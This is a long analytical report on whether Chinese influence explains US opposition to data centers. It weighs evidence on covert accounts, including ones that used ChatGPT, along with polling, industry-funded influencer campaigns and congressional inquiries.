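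Lyman doesn't compare the 14 wins in 16 finished campaigns with how residents fared where the party stayed away. Those residents may have done just as well. By June, more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned data centers, according to Spotlight PA (2026), which described their efforts as a series of separate fights. Even if the party had decided every campaign on Lyman's list, it would have decided the outcome for only about one in seventy of those data centers.

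The evidence of payment is even weaker. The institute's findings page lists the six nonprofits that received Singham's $278 million, and the PSL is not one of them. Investigators might still find that he supports the party in some other way, or that its leaders answer to people he pays. The problem with the first report was that CodePink, which takes Singham's money, has done little about data centers. The PSL has done a lot about them, but no payment to it from Singham has been documented so far. As a socialist party, it also has its own reasons to campaign against Amazon and Blackstone, without encouragement from anyone in Shanghai.

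### Accusations in Utah and the cost of a local campaign

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television program Shark Tank, went much further than Lyman. He is behind the planned Utah data center that CodePink attacked, which was to cover about 40,000 acres. In May he said that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of foreign money might be behind the opposition, and he accused two Utah organisations of being "cells" working for the Chinese government.

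His company referred Halper to a website about the groups' tax filings. The foreign-linked money listed there that could have helped the opposition came to tens of thousands of dollars. The site also listed a $460,000 donation from 2022 that went towards Evan McMullin's unsuccessful Senate campaign that year.

One of the supposed cells, Elevate Strategies, is a consultancy for Democratic candidates. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, senior partner Gabi Finlayson said the firm had posted about the data center but that nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government". The other, Alliance for a Better Utah, has sued on behalf of five residents who say the county didn't consult them properly. NPR checked the alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in each year for a decade. That makes O'Leary's talk of millions hard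 to believe, though a 2024 filing can't show what the group received in 2026. The alliance responded with a video that displayed a hammer and sickle and asked Utahns for donations.

Opponents elsewhere have fought data centers with little money. Kyle Schmidt, who has voted for Trump three times, organized his neighbors against a Google data center outside Tulsa, Oklahoma. They are paying for a lawsuit with small donations collected by knocking on doors and holding a barbecue in a parking lot. Their one large donor, the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, gave $15,000. Schmidt called the talk of a foreign plot "gaslighting 101".

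His case suggests that neighbors can take on Google with money raised at a barbecue, so foreign funding isn't needed to explain their success. But a few tens of thousands of dollars from a foreign government could also make a real difference to such a group, and a payment that small wouldn't stand out in a study of billion-dollar foundations. Investigators would have to look at the accounts of local groups to find it, whereas Lyman and the American Energy Institute mostly looked at those of national groups.

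Several specialists doubt that foreign money explains much of the opposition. Tamara Kneese, a researcher at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit supported by the technology industry, told Halper that it was hard to make a case for foreign influence when people in very small communities come to meetings angry about things that affect them directly. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls Chinese propaganda against data centers "a real problem" but thinks China "isn't the reason AI buildouts are unpopular".

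Lyman partly agrees. He told Halper that foreign propaganda is only one factor and that Americans "have serious concerns that need to be heard". He also said most of the foreign resources go into coordinated social media campaigns, and gave CodePink's videos as an example. His May report is mainly about grants to nonprofits and has no figure for spending on social media.

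## Covert Chinese accounts and their effect on public opinion

Lyman gave no figures for the social media campaigns he blamed, but two technology companies have provided some evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Chinese operators had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. In August, X said it had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about American AI and energy policy. These findings are the best evidence so far that people in China have secretly tried to turn Americans against data centers, but almost nobody seems to have seen the posts.

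### OpenAI's findings in June

On June 10, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Both groups' operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

Only one group worked on data centers, in a campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon." The group asked for short English comments and images saying that data centers were driving up demand for electricity and that ordinary households were paying for it. It also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. A set of probably fake accounts posted the results on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to real local news stories.

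The same operators also targeted Chinese dissidents. They asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on Li Ying, a critic of Beijing known online as Teacher Li, but it refused. People running fake accounts for advertising money would have little reason to target dissidents, so this supports OpenAI's view that the operators were serving the Chinese state.

OpenAI thought the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. Some of the evidence came from internal work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to polish. But OpenAI did not name the company or its clients, or say that any client had ordered the posts about data centers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, was less careful. Its *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) described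 the operators as working "on behalf of Beijing", although a provincial contractor might have chosen the subject without instruction from the central government.

If OpenAI is right, the campaign is evidence that parts of the Chinese state covertly promote opposition to data centers, but not that Beijing directs that opposition. The operators posed as Americans and are not known to have paid or instructed any real ones.

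The second group mostly posted about tariffs and American technological dominance. Its operators wanted cartoons of Trump and specified that none should show Xi. In one cartoon, Trump swings a mallet at a wall labeled "Global Future", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Some of the prompts contained terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. OpenAI also connected them to X accounts that falsely complained of ChatGPT data breaches.

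Neither campaign seems to have won much of an audience. For the data center posts, OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) gave the tariff campaign the lowest rating on a scale of how far influence operations spread, but did not rate the data center campaign separately. OpenAI also published no count of the data center campaign's accounts, posts or views, so outsiders could not check its judgment from the report alone.

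OpenAI needs data centers to train and run its models, and its report calls them "a foundation of US technological leadership". The company had an interest in making opponents of data centers look like dupes of China. Finding that the campaign failed was less useful to OpenAI, so that finding is more credible than the report's warnings about the campaign's significance.

### X's 200 accounts

On the evening of August 27, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 fake accounts under common control. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes most of the announcement. Of these accounts, 200 had posted in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". They claimed that data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining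 the grid, and some shared AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

The 200 accounts made up 0.1 percent of the 200,000, and X did not say what the rest were doing. It also did not say why it suspected China, who the operators worked for, or how many people had seen the posts. It gave no indication of its confidence beyond the word "suspected."

Some headlines gave a very different impression. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire article *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that the accounts posting about AI and energy were "at the center of the effort", which X had not said. Walker (2026) was more careful than the headline of her Axios article, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. She wrote that organic opposition was "very real", whatever foreign campaigns had contributed.

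Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had found little Chinese activity in June, went looking for the posts. His university keeps data from accounts that X has suspended, and he searched it for the hashtag #capacityauction, which appeared in X's screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports what he found:

- 90 posts, all from January 2026, many of them just links to news about the auction;
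- at least 59 accounts with no engagement at all;
- two or three posts from each account before X suspended it.

"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. X's announcement had 3.2 million views. Linvill searched for only one hashtag, so there were probably other posts, and he has not accounted for all 200 accounts. But X has published nothing to suggest that the other posts reached more people.

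Some of the posts in X's screenshots had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill called the two sets of findings "very, very clearly connected". Both companies probably found the same small campaign. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI companies that depend on data centers, so X had much the same interest as OpenAI in blaming China. X also disclosed much less than OpenAI did.

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. He may not have seen the report from Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation. Andy Masley, a blogger who follows the politics of data centers, considers that report the most serious evidence of foreign interference. His post *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful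 role* says that Alethea counted roughly 700 references to data centers by state outlets in China, Russia and Iran in the first half of 2026, a small part of what those outlets published about AI. It also says that Alethea's Chinese examples were mostly coverage published openly by state media, and that the fake news stories Alethea found came from a Russian network and were about data centers in Armenia.

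Alethea also found anonymous Facebook pages, run from Bangladesh, that seemed to be posting against data centers just to attract clicks. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* describes a similar case. A page for fans of Alabama's football team told the mostly true story of a woman who turned down $26 million for her family's farm, but set it in Alabama instead of Kentucky. So China isn't necessarily behind a fake account that attacks data centers.

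### When opinion changed

Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, has four times asked registered voters the same question about a data center near their home. In August 2025, 43 percent were in support and 42 percent were opposed. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21 percent and opposition had risen to 71 percent. The latest poll, in mid-August, found 75 percent opposed, and more than six in ten strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats.

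Other pollsters have found the same trend. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* has the earliest figures, from March 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares two surveys from 2026, and Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) covers January to October.

| Poll | Site in the question | Opposed in 2025 | Opposed in 2026 |
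|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March), 52% (December) | 65% (April) |
| Heatmap poll | Near home | 42% (August) | 51% (February), 71% (May), 75% (August) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Local area | | 49% (February–March), 61% (June–July) |
| Politico | Within three miles of home | | 28% (January), 50% (October) |

The level of opposition varies a good deal between polls. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a survey in which 38 percent would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose one, although 49 percent also favored a moratorium on new construction. In late November, after the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition well below Heatmap's figure. Some surveys let people choose neither support nor opposition, which probably explains part of the difference.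 Heatmap never changed its wording, so this can't explain the trend.

The only covert posts about data centers with a known date are from January 2026. In the Change Research polls, opposition had already doubled by early December 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase up to April 2026 had taken place. But in Heatmap's polls the largest jump, of 20 points, came between February and May, shortly after the posts appeared, so the dates alone don't rule out an effect. The lack of an audience is much better evidence against one, because ninety posts that hardly anyone saw could not have changed the opinions of a fifth of the country's voters.

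### The reasons people give

The covert posts were mostly about electricity, one of the public's main complaints. The share of voters who blame new data centers "a lot" for rising power prices rose from 28 percent in August 2025 to more than half in May 2026, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*.

But the operators picked a complaint about electricity that Americans already had well before January. When Change Research invited comments in March 2025, nearly a third of the substantive answers were about energy demand. Others mentioned water and noise, and several people named projects near them, including Musk's in Memphis.

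The complaint also has some basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that grid authorities in the PJM region approved 130 transmission projects in 2024 solely to connect data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into charges that all customers pay, according to NationofChange. People can still blame data centers for more than they caused. Geoff Doyle of Oneonta, New York, described a bill that rose from $250 in October 2025 to $529 the following July. Summer weather may explain some of that, and Oneonta is outside the PJM region.

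Changes in other complaints are harder to connect to the posts. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center asked about five possible harms in January and again in the summer of 2026. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose 19 points, from 30 to 49 percent. The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose 12 points, from 38 to 50 percent. If the covert posts had been driving opinion, concern about energy costs, the subject of the posts, should probably have risen the most.

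A Harvard survey from November 2025 also found that quality of life counted about twice as much as electricity prices in explaining whether people would support a local data center, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Dawn Vogel, a Republican local official who backed a moratorium, said in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* that the issue was the best use of land and natural resources. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data center projects in August. He said that China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted after listening to constituents. A governor would be unlikely to admit to falling for foreign propaganda, but Texas did have a practical problem, since the projects called for five times as much power as the state could supply.

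However, most opponents don't seem to live near a data center. In the survey Axios reported in June, only 8 percent of them knew of one near their home. The rest must have formed their views from what they read, watched and heard, so propaganda could in principle have influenced them. But it would have had to compete with a huge amount of American material. One pro-industry YouTube advertisement aimed at Texans had more than 12 million views by early June, according to Heatmap.

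### Masley's case and the accounts nobody has found

Masley made the fullest skeptical case on August 8, almost three weeks before X's announcement. He describes the backlash as a panic and thinks bad reporting caused much of it. He looked for evidence of a foreign plot and found little, a finding that is somewhat more credible because a plot would be a convenient explanation for someone with his views.

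Masley mainly argues that he can usually trace arguments against data centers to American sources. Google searches for "AI water" first spiked in May 2025, when Bloomberg and the New York Times published prominent articles on the subject, and he says people who talk to him about water often mention one of those articles. He also thinks the reaction was predictable, because data centers are huge buildings that use as much power as cities, belong to an unpopular industry and serve customers who live elsewhere. Americans resist other large projects too. He says about 30 percent of proposed wind and solar projects are also canceled, though he admits that he has not studied the comparison closely and that some fail because they have trouble connecting to the grid.

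One of his arguments is weak. He thinks the operators' use of ChatGPT makes Chinese state involvement less likely, since a government serious about secrecy would avoid an American company's product. But OpenAI has also caught a person linked to Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT to plan operations against Japan's prime minister, so Chinese officials can evidently be careless.

The best reply to Masley is that investigators have found only the operations that were easy to find. X suspended accounts whose operators gave themselves away, and OpenAI can see only people who use its models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such work emphasizes Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI couldn't detect their use. In one report, the Data Center Bandwagon operators also proposed a larger effort that would create believable, everyday Facebook personas, work through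 groups and paid advertisements, and keep backup accounts. OpenAI doesn't say whether they carried this out. So the 200 accounts are a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

Even a much larger operation might have had little effect, though. Renée DiResta used to study such networks at Stanford University, and in 2022 her team analyzed six Chinese and Iranian ones that had targeted that year's American midterms. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, almost 8,000 times the number of posts Linvill found, and 84 percent of the tweets got no likes. "Evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. But one tweet drew more than 31,000 engagements, and an Iranian network gained some attention on Reddit.

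A hidden campaign that turned most Americans against data centers would have needed popular posts, which are hard to hide because researchers can look into who started them. Masley reports that Dina Sadek, an analyst at Graphika, which studies online networks, said research showed that domestic actors were leading the online reaction. Undetected accounts are therefore not a good explanation for the national polls.

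The argument is stronger for local disputes. A county board may have only a few members, and a few dozen angry residents at a hearing can change their votes. The Party for Socialism and Liberation's campaign in Prince George's County, which Masley accepts as a real success, shows how much a small group can do in person. Fake accounts can't attend a hearing, but they could spread a rumor in a town's Facebook group or persuade real neighbors to go. No one has documented a Chinese account doing this in a data center dispute.

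The closest precedent is from 2022, when Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. FDD cites it as evidence that the data center posts fit a pattern, and recommends sanctions on the contractors who run such operations. Masley cites it as evidence that such operations don't work, because the security firm Mandiant found the posts got little engagement. Both are right, since a government can keep trying something that rarely succeeds. DiResta supports removing even failed networks, because fake accounts left online can slowly build credibility.

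X could settle some of this by publishing view counts for the 200 accounts and letting outsiders examine their posts, as Twitter did with the 2022 networks the day before Musk bought the company. Measuring local effects would be harder, because researchers would need to know which towns' residents had seen the posts and compare those towns with similar ones where nobody had.

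## The industry-funded campaign about the Chinese threat

In early April 2026, about three months after the covert Chinese posts about electricity bills, at least two American parenting influencers told their followers that the country should keep building AI at home. Their posts were part of a campaign by a nonprofit called Build American AI, which soon wanted other influencers to warn about China. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, accused Beijing in the Washington Examiner of telling Americans to stop building. Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, who both appeared in the Daily Wire's attack on the Sanders panel, help fund the super PAC behind Build American AI. So several of the people who linked AI's critics to China had money at stake, or worked for people who did.

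### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million helping politicians of both parties who were friendly to AI and opposing those it thought were holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). One affiliated committee, Think Big, works on Democratic races, and another, American Mission, works on Republican ones. In October 2026, a third began running advertisements for supporters of data centers.

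In early December, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of federal filings, showed that the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million. Nearly all the money came from four people. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million. NOTUS reported that the super PAC also named Lonsdale as one of its main donors in 2025, but the tracker does not list him among the top donors, so the size of his contribution is unclear.

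The network itself gave a much higher total in April, when it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference might be pledges, or donations to Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Federal filings show that Leading the Future had given the nonprofit $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Yet the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption that year.

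The nonprofit was campaigning about China before it involved influencers. It said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but it had spent at least half a million dollars on online advertisements to find them. The advertisements asked people to enter their contact details to help American AI "beat China". Most of the supporters are probably real people, though signing up took little commitment.

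OpenAI denies funding any of this. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, says that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct Leading the Future. But on May 3 Leamer had texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" through the super PAC's two leaders. The super PAC said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he named OpenAI. Still, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on creating the network, and the June statement doesn't mention his role.

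### The offer to influencers

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, learned about the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. Several other creators then confirmed the details to her, and WIRED published her investigation in early May. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group critical of big technology companies, reprints long excerpts from her article.

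Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". In the sample text, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to win in AI, worries that it could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

The two posts from early April were milder. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said that AI helped her stay organised and that it was important to "keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Neither mentioned China in the lines Lorenz quotes. Both labeled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who the advertisement was for, so viewers could not tell from the posts that the money traced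 back to Build American AI, a group backed by AI investors.

The choice of messengers made that omission more important. Build American AI had started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and according to its briefing document, it now also wanted left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle influencers. Their audiences would probably have been more suspicious of the same words from Andreessen or a Republican consultant.

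In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, had exposed. One of the accounts they linked to the group mocked people who fear AI, according to Obsolete. Another, "John Doomer", posed as someone who did, and posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Anyone who took him for a real campaigner would have thought worse of other campaigners. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon also invented Americans with political opinions, though they were probably working for a foreign state. Nobody has shown that the super PAC's donors knew about the accounts.

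### Leamer, Lonsdale and the reaction to the panel

Bessent and others had attacked Sanders' guest list before the event, and Leamer joined the criticism on X. He wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" zoom into an "anti innovation party", according to Robert Wright's newsletter NonZero. The description of the organizations is fair, since the state runs Tsinghua and the Beijing city government oversees Zeng's institute. But Leamer also reposted a false claim that Sanders was "endorsing America's surrender to China", when Sanders had asked for an agreement that would bind both countries.

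The same week, Leamer appeared as an expert in a New York Post column by Lydia Moynihan. Moynihan wrote that socialists, Hollywood unions, January 6 organizers and Chinese officials were "now aligned in trying to slow down American AI development". This is another argument from convergence, and her list weakens it, because January 6 organizers and Hollywood unions are unlikely to have got their politics from Beijing. People can evidently reach this position from very different political starting points. On the day of the panel, Tegmark also appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, who sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP" going into commercial breaks.

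Leamer told Moynihan that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing fear of AI "with zero regard for the consequences". Moynihan then reported on that ecosystem's funding, citing a count by a conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, of more than $611 million in gifts to candidates, political nonprofits and AI safety organisations. The gifts came from donors connected to Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* pointed out that Moynihan did not tell readers who funded Leamer's group. The group's funding from Andreessen was relevant to Leamer's claims if Moskovitz's money was relevant to those of AI's critics.

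The Daily Wire also didn't mention that Lonsdale and Andreessen had both helped fund a super PAC on the subject. Stoll introduced Lonsdale as a co-founder of Palantir and Andreessen as a prominent voice in technology. Along with his accusation about China and the American left, Lonsdale said that the United States had already opened a "significant civilizational lead" in AI. He presumably meant that Americans should protect the lead, but a large lead also gives the United States more time to test its models or to negotiate, which makes it harder to justify his view that any delay would be dangerous.

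According to Capelouto, the head of the American Edge Project wrote that "Beijing cannot out-build us" in his own accusation, which relied on the Washington Free Beacon's story about Chinese state media. That is hard to reconcile with Leamer's claim that if Americans don't build a data center, China gets to build it first. Both call for continued building, but they rely on opposite estimates of what China can do.

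### Wright's comparison with McCarthyism

Wright sees the campaign as a business strategy. His essay *AI and the New McCarthyism*, published in the week of the panel, names Leamer's funders and argues that they worry less about Sanders' support for cooperation with China than about regulation at home, such as the data center moratorium. If the public sees AI as a race for national survival, anything that slows American companies looks like help for the enemy, whether it is a treaty or a domestic safety law. Wright calls the accusation of disloyalty a "dual-use technology" because it discourages both kinds of restraint, both of which would cut into revenue.

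Tegmark had told Wright much the same thing in an interview, saying that the easiest way for American companies to avoid regulation was to say "But China!", after which "regulators back off". The argument sometimes works, but it has also failed badly, as when the Senate rejected preemption in 2025. By June 2026 the network itself had begun to accept some state regulation. Build American AI had endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill after it passed, and Leading the Future had endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores.

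Wright limits the comparison with Joseph McCarthy, the senator who accused Americans of communist sympathies in the early 1950s. He writes that Leamer "is certainly no Joseph McCarthy" and has not tried to get anyone fired for their views. Wright also doesn't expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists, since Americans fear China less than they came to fear Soviet communism. McCarthy could also summon witnesses as chairman of a Senate subcommittee, while Leamer can only write and post.

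The comparison holds only for the tactic of discrediting people by suggesting, without evidence, that they are helping an enemy. Wright thinks this could especially harm the many people of Chinese ancestry in American technology, who may become afraid to argue for regulation. He gives no example of this, but the worry is reasonable when critics treat contact with Chinese scientists as suspect.

Wright's account of motive is harder to confirm. The donors would gain from lighter regulation, and they pay for a group whose director attacks supporters of regulation as friends of Beijing. That doesn't show that Brockman or Andreessen asked for those attacks, or that Leamer doesn't believe them. Wright also isn't neutral. Both American researchers on the panel had been guests on his podcast, and he was about to publish a book arguing that AI requires people to overcome tribalism.

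He also concedes that a moratorium or heavy tax in one country would achieve less than its supporters hope, because companies could build their data centers abroad. He proposes an international minimum tax, like the 15 percent corporate minimum that 136 countries agreed to. Leamer would reject that proposal, but he agrees that a country acting alone could lose construction to others.

### The case for the campaign

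The campaign's supporters can say competition with China is real, and specialists without a stake in Leading the Future agree. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was "running several different AI races" at once. He recommended export controls, support for open-source models and help for the data center buildout, the last of which is close to what Leamer wants. Chan also said the long-run winner would be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains, which is a considerably more complicated race than the one in the influencers' script.

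Americans are also entitled to pay for political speech. FARA does not apply to Build American AI unless it acts for a foreign principal, and nobody has suggested that it does. Unlike the Chinese accounts, Brockman and Andreessen are taking part in their own country's politics. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission, two super PACs in the same network, hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies. The complaint is about the super PACs' reporting and does not concern the influencers.

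Supporters of stricter rules use some of the same methods. AI safety groups have also backed creators' videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, calls for tighter regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit associated with it. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with OpenAI and would have to follow whatever rules Congress writes.

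As with groups opposing data centers, a donor's identity is a reason to check a claim, but the check has to be about the claim itself. Lorenz found a price, a briefing document and sample text, which are better evidence of direction than anyone has produced for Beijing and the movement against data centers. But the sample text could still have been right. Its warning about data has some basis if Americans use Chinese AI services, though an American lead in AI wouldn't stop them. Its warning about jobs is weaker, because American AI could replace American workers just as well.

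It is doubtful that the campaign changed many minds. No view counts for the influencers' videos have come out, and opposition to data centers kept rising through the summer. The super PACs' largest bet in the general election, Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham of South Carolina, also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network had put $5.2 million into her race. Voters had many other things to consider, so her defeat is weak evidence of whether they believed the warnings about China.

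### The article in People's Daily

On June 10, the day OpenAI reported on the Chinese accounts, the Communist Party's newspaper used Lorenz's investigation for its own purposes. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retells her findings fairly closely, including the $5,000 offers and the sample text. It exaggerates Leading the Future's fundraising as "hundreds of millions of dollars", more than the super PAC itself claimed.

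The article goes well beyond what Lorenz found. It describes the influencer campaign as an extension of an official American effort to present Chinese AI as a threat, alongside an intelligence assessment, a congressional hearing and a government evaluation of Chinese models. Its evidence is that the influencers' scripts "closely mirror the language in official reports". It cites no payment, instruction or meeting connecting the government to SM4. Muse and Lyman reasoned the same way about Beijing and the data center movement.

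Lorenz's reporting proved useful to Beijing, but she got the story because an American marketing agency offered her the job.

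## How Congress and the Trump administration took up the accusation

On June 10, the day People's Daily published its article, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to stop the construction of American data centers. A cabinet secretary and three House Republicans had already suggested that foreigners were involved. In September President Trump extended the charge to people who run American AI companies.

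By early December, none of them had published evidence that Beijing directs or pays for the opposition. A House committee and a federal grand jury, which can both compel answers, are investigating Neville Roy Singham's money. The House inquiry began months before the Sanders panel.

| Date | Who acted | What they wanted | Power behind it | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
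| September 2025 to October 2026 | House Ways and Means Committee | Records from three nonprofits that Singham funded | Letters, then subpoenas | The groups refused |
| June 4, 2026 | Brett Guthrie and two colleagues | A briefing from the FBI and two White House advisers | Voluntary request | No published finding |
| June 10 | Cotton | A Justice Department investigation | Voluntary request | No FARA charge announced |
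| Late June | Justice Department | Evidence about Singham's finances | Grand jury subpoenas | No indictment reported |
| July 21 | Six House Republicans | A check on FARA and disclosure in AI advocacy | Voluntary request | No published finding |

### An inquiry that began before the panel

On September 4, 2025, Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, first asked the People's Forum for records. He sent similar letters to Tricontinental and BreakThrough News on February 9, 2026. The committee writes tax law, and Smith wanted to know whether groups with foreign ties like theirs should be exempt from tax. He held a hearing on the subject on February 10. The committee says its work has led it to refer eleven nonprofits to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can revoke their tax exemptions.

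Smith and all the other Republicans on the committee also urged Scott Bessent to crack down on nonprofits they accused of fraud and of promoting "anti-American" ideals, Fox News reported. Bessent was both Treasury secretary and acting head of the IRS when they wrote to him, so an official who attacked Sanders' guest list also had authority over the tax status of Singham's groups. On April 8, Smith's committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for a briefing on what the IRS was doing about nonprofits that might be helping Beijing in American elections, according to ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* (2026), a tracker of inquiries into nonprofits.

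The tracker's entries on these letters do not mention AI. They appear in a long list of Republican inquiries from that spring, including ones into Planned Parenthood, the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue and a climate law institute. Smith would probably have pursued Singham's groups even if Sanders had never held the panel.

### Burgum's remark and the June letters

The accusation about data centers reached the cabinet in May. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at an event called "Harnessing American Power" that opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to NPR. Some of the groups involved do take foreign money, mainly from European foundations, but the residents who come to county meetings are still local. Burgum's department manages federal land and has no part in enforcing FARA, so his remark mattered mainly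 as a sign that the administration took the theory seriously.

Others went further that month. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Michael Rosen wrote that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" the campaign against data centers through Sanders. This is a claim that Beijing is directing a sitting senator, and the only evidence Rosen gives for Sanders' role is the panel, where none of the four guests brought up data centers. On All-In, a podcast hosted by wealthy technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as if "there might be a CCP-funded campaign". One of the regular hosts, David Sacks, had until recently been Trump's special adviser on AI.

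On June 4 Guthrie, Bob Latta of Ohio and John Joyce of Pennsylvania wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who co-chair the president's council of science advisers. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns against American AI and asked for a briefing by June 18, according to Gizmodo. In March Guthrie had said he wasn't sure any such campaigns were happening. The main new evidence since then was the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, which the three men cited along with work by Power the Future, an energy advocacy group. Because they asked for a briefing and not a public report, the recipients could have answered privately.

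OpenAI's report on covert Chinese accounts came out six days later and was better evidence than anything from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. But Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that China was trying to interfere in an existing debate and that this was "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate".

Guthrie himself seems to regard the complaint about electricity bills as legitimate. Local officials in his Republican district were pushing back on data centers, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. He said it was "critical" for the companies building data centers to pay for their own electricity, and he wanted to write into law Trump's ratepayer protection pledge, in which companies promise to do so. He would have little reason to legislate on the complaint if he thought China had invented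 it.

Cotton's request carried more weight because he chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. In his letter to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, Cotton (2026) cited only two sources, both public: the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and the New York Times' 2023 investigation of Singham. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had "disclosed" a covert Chinese campaign, which makes it sound as though he had revealed secret intelligence. Cotton may have seen classified material that supports him, but he does not say so.

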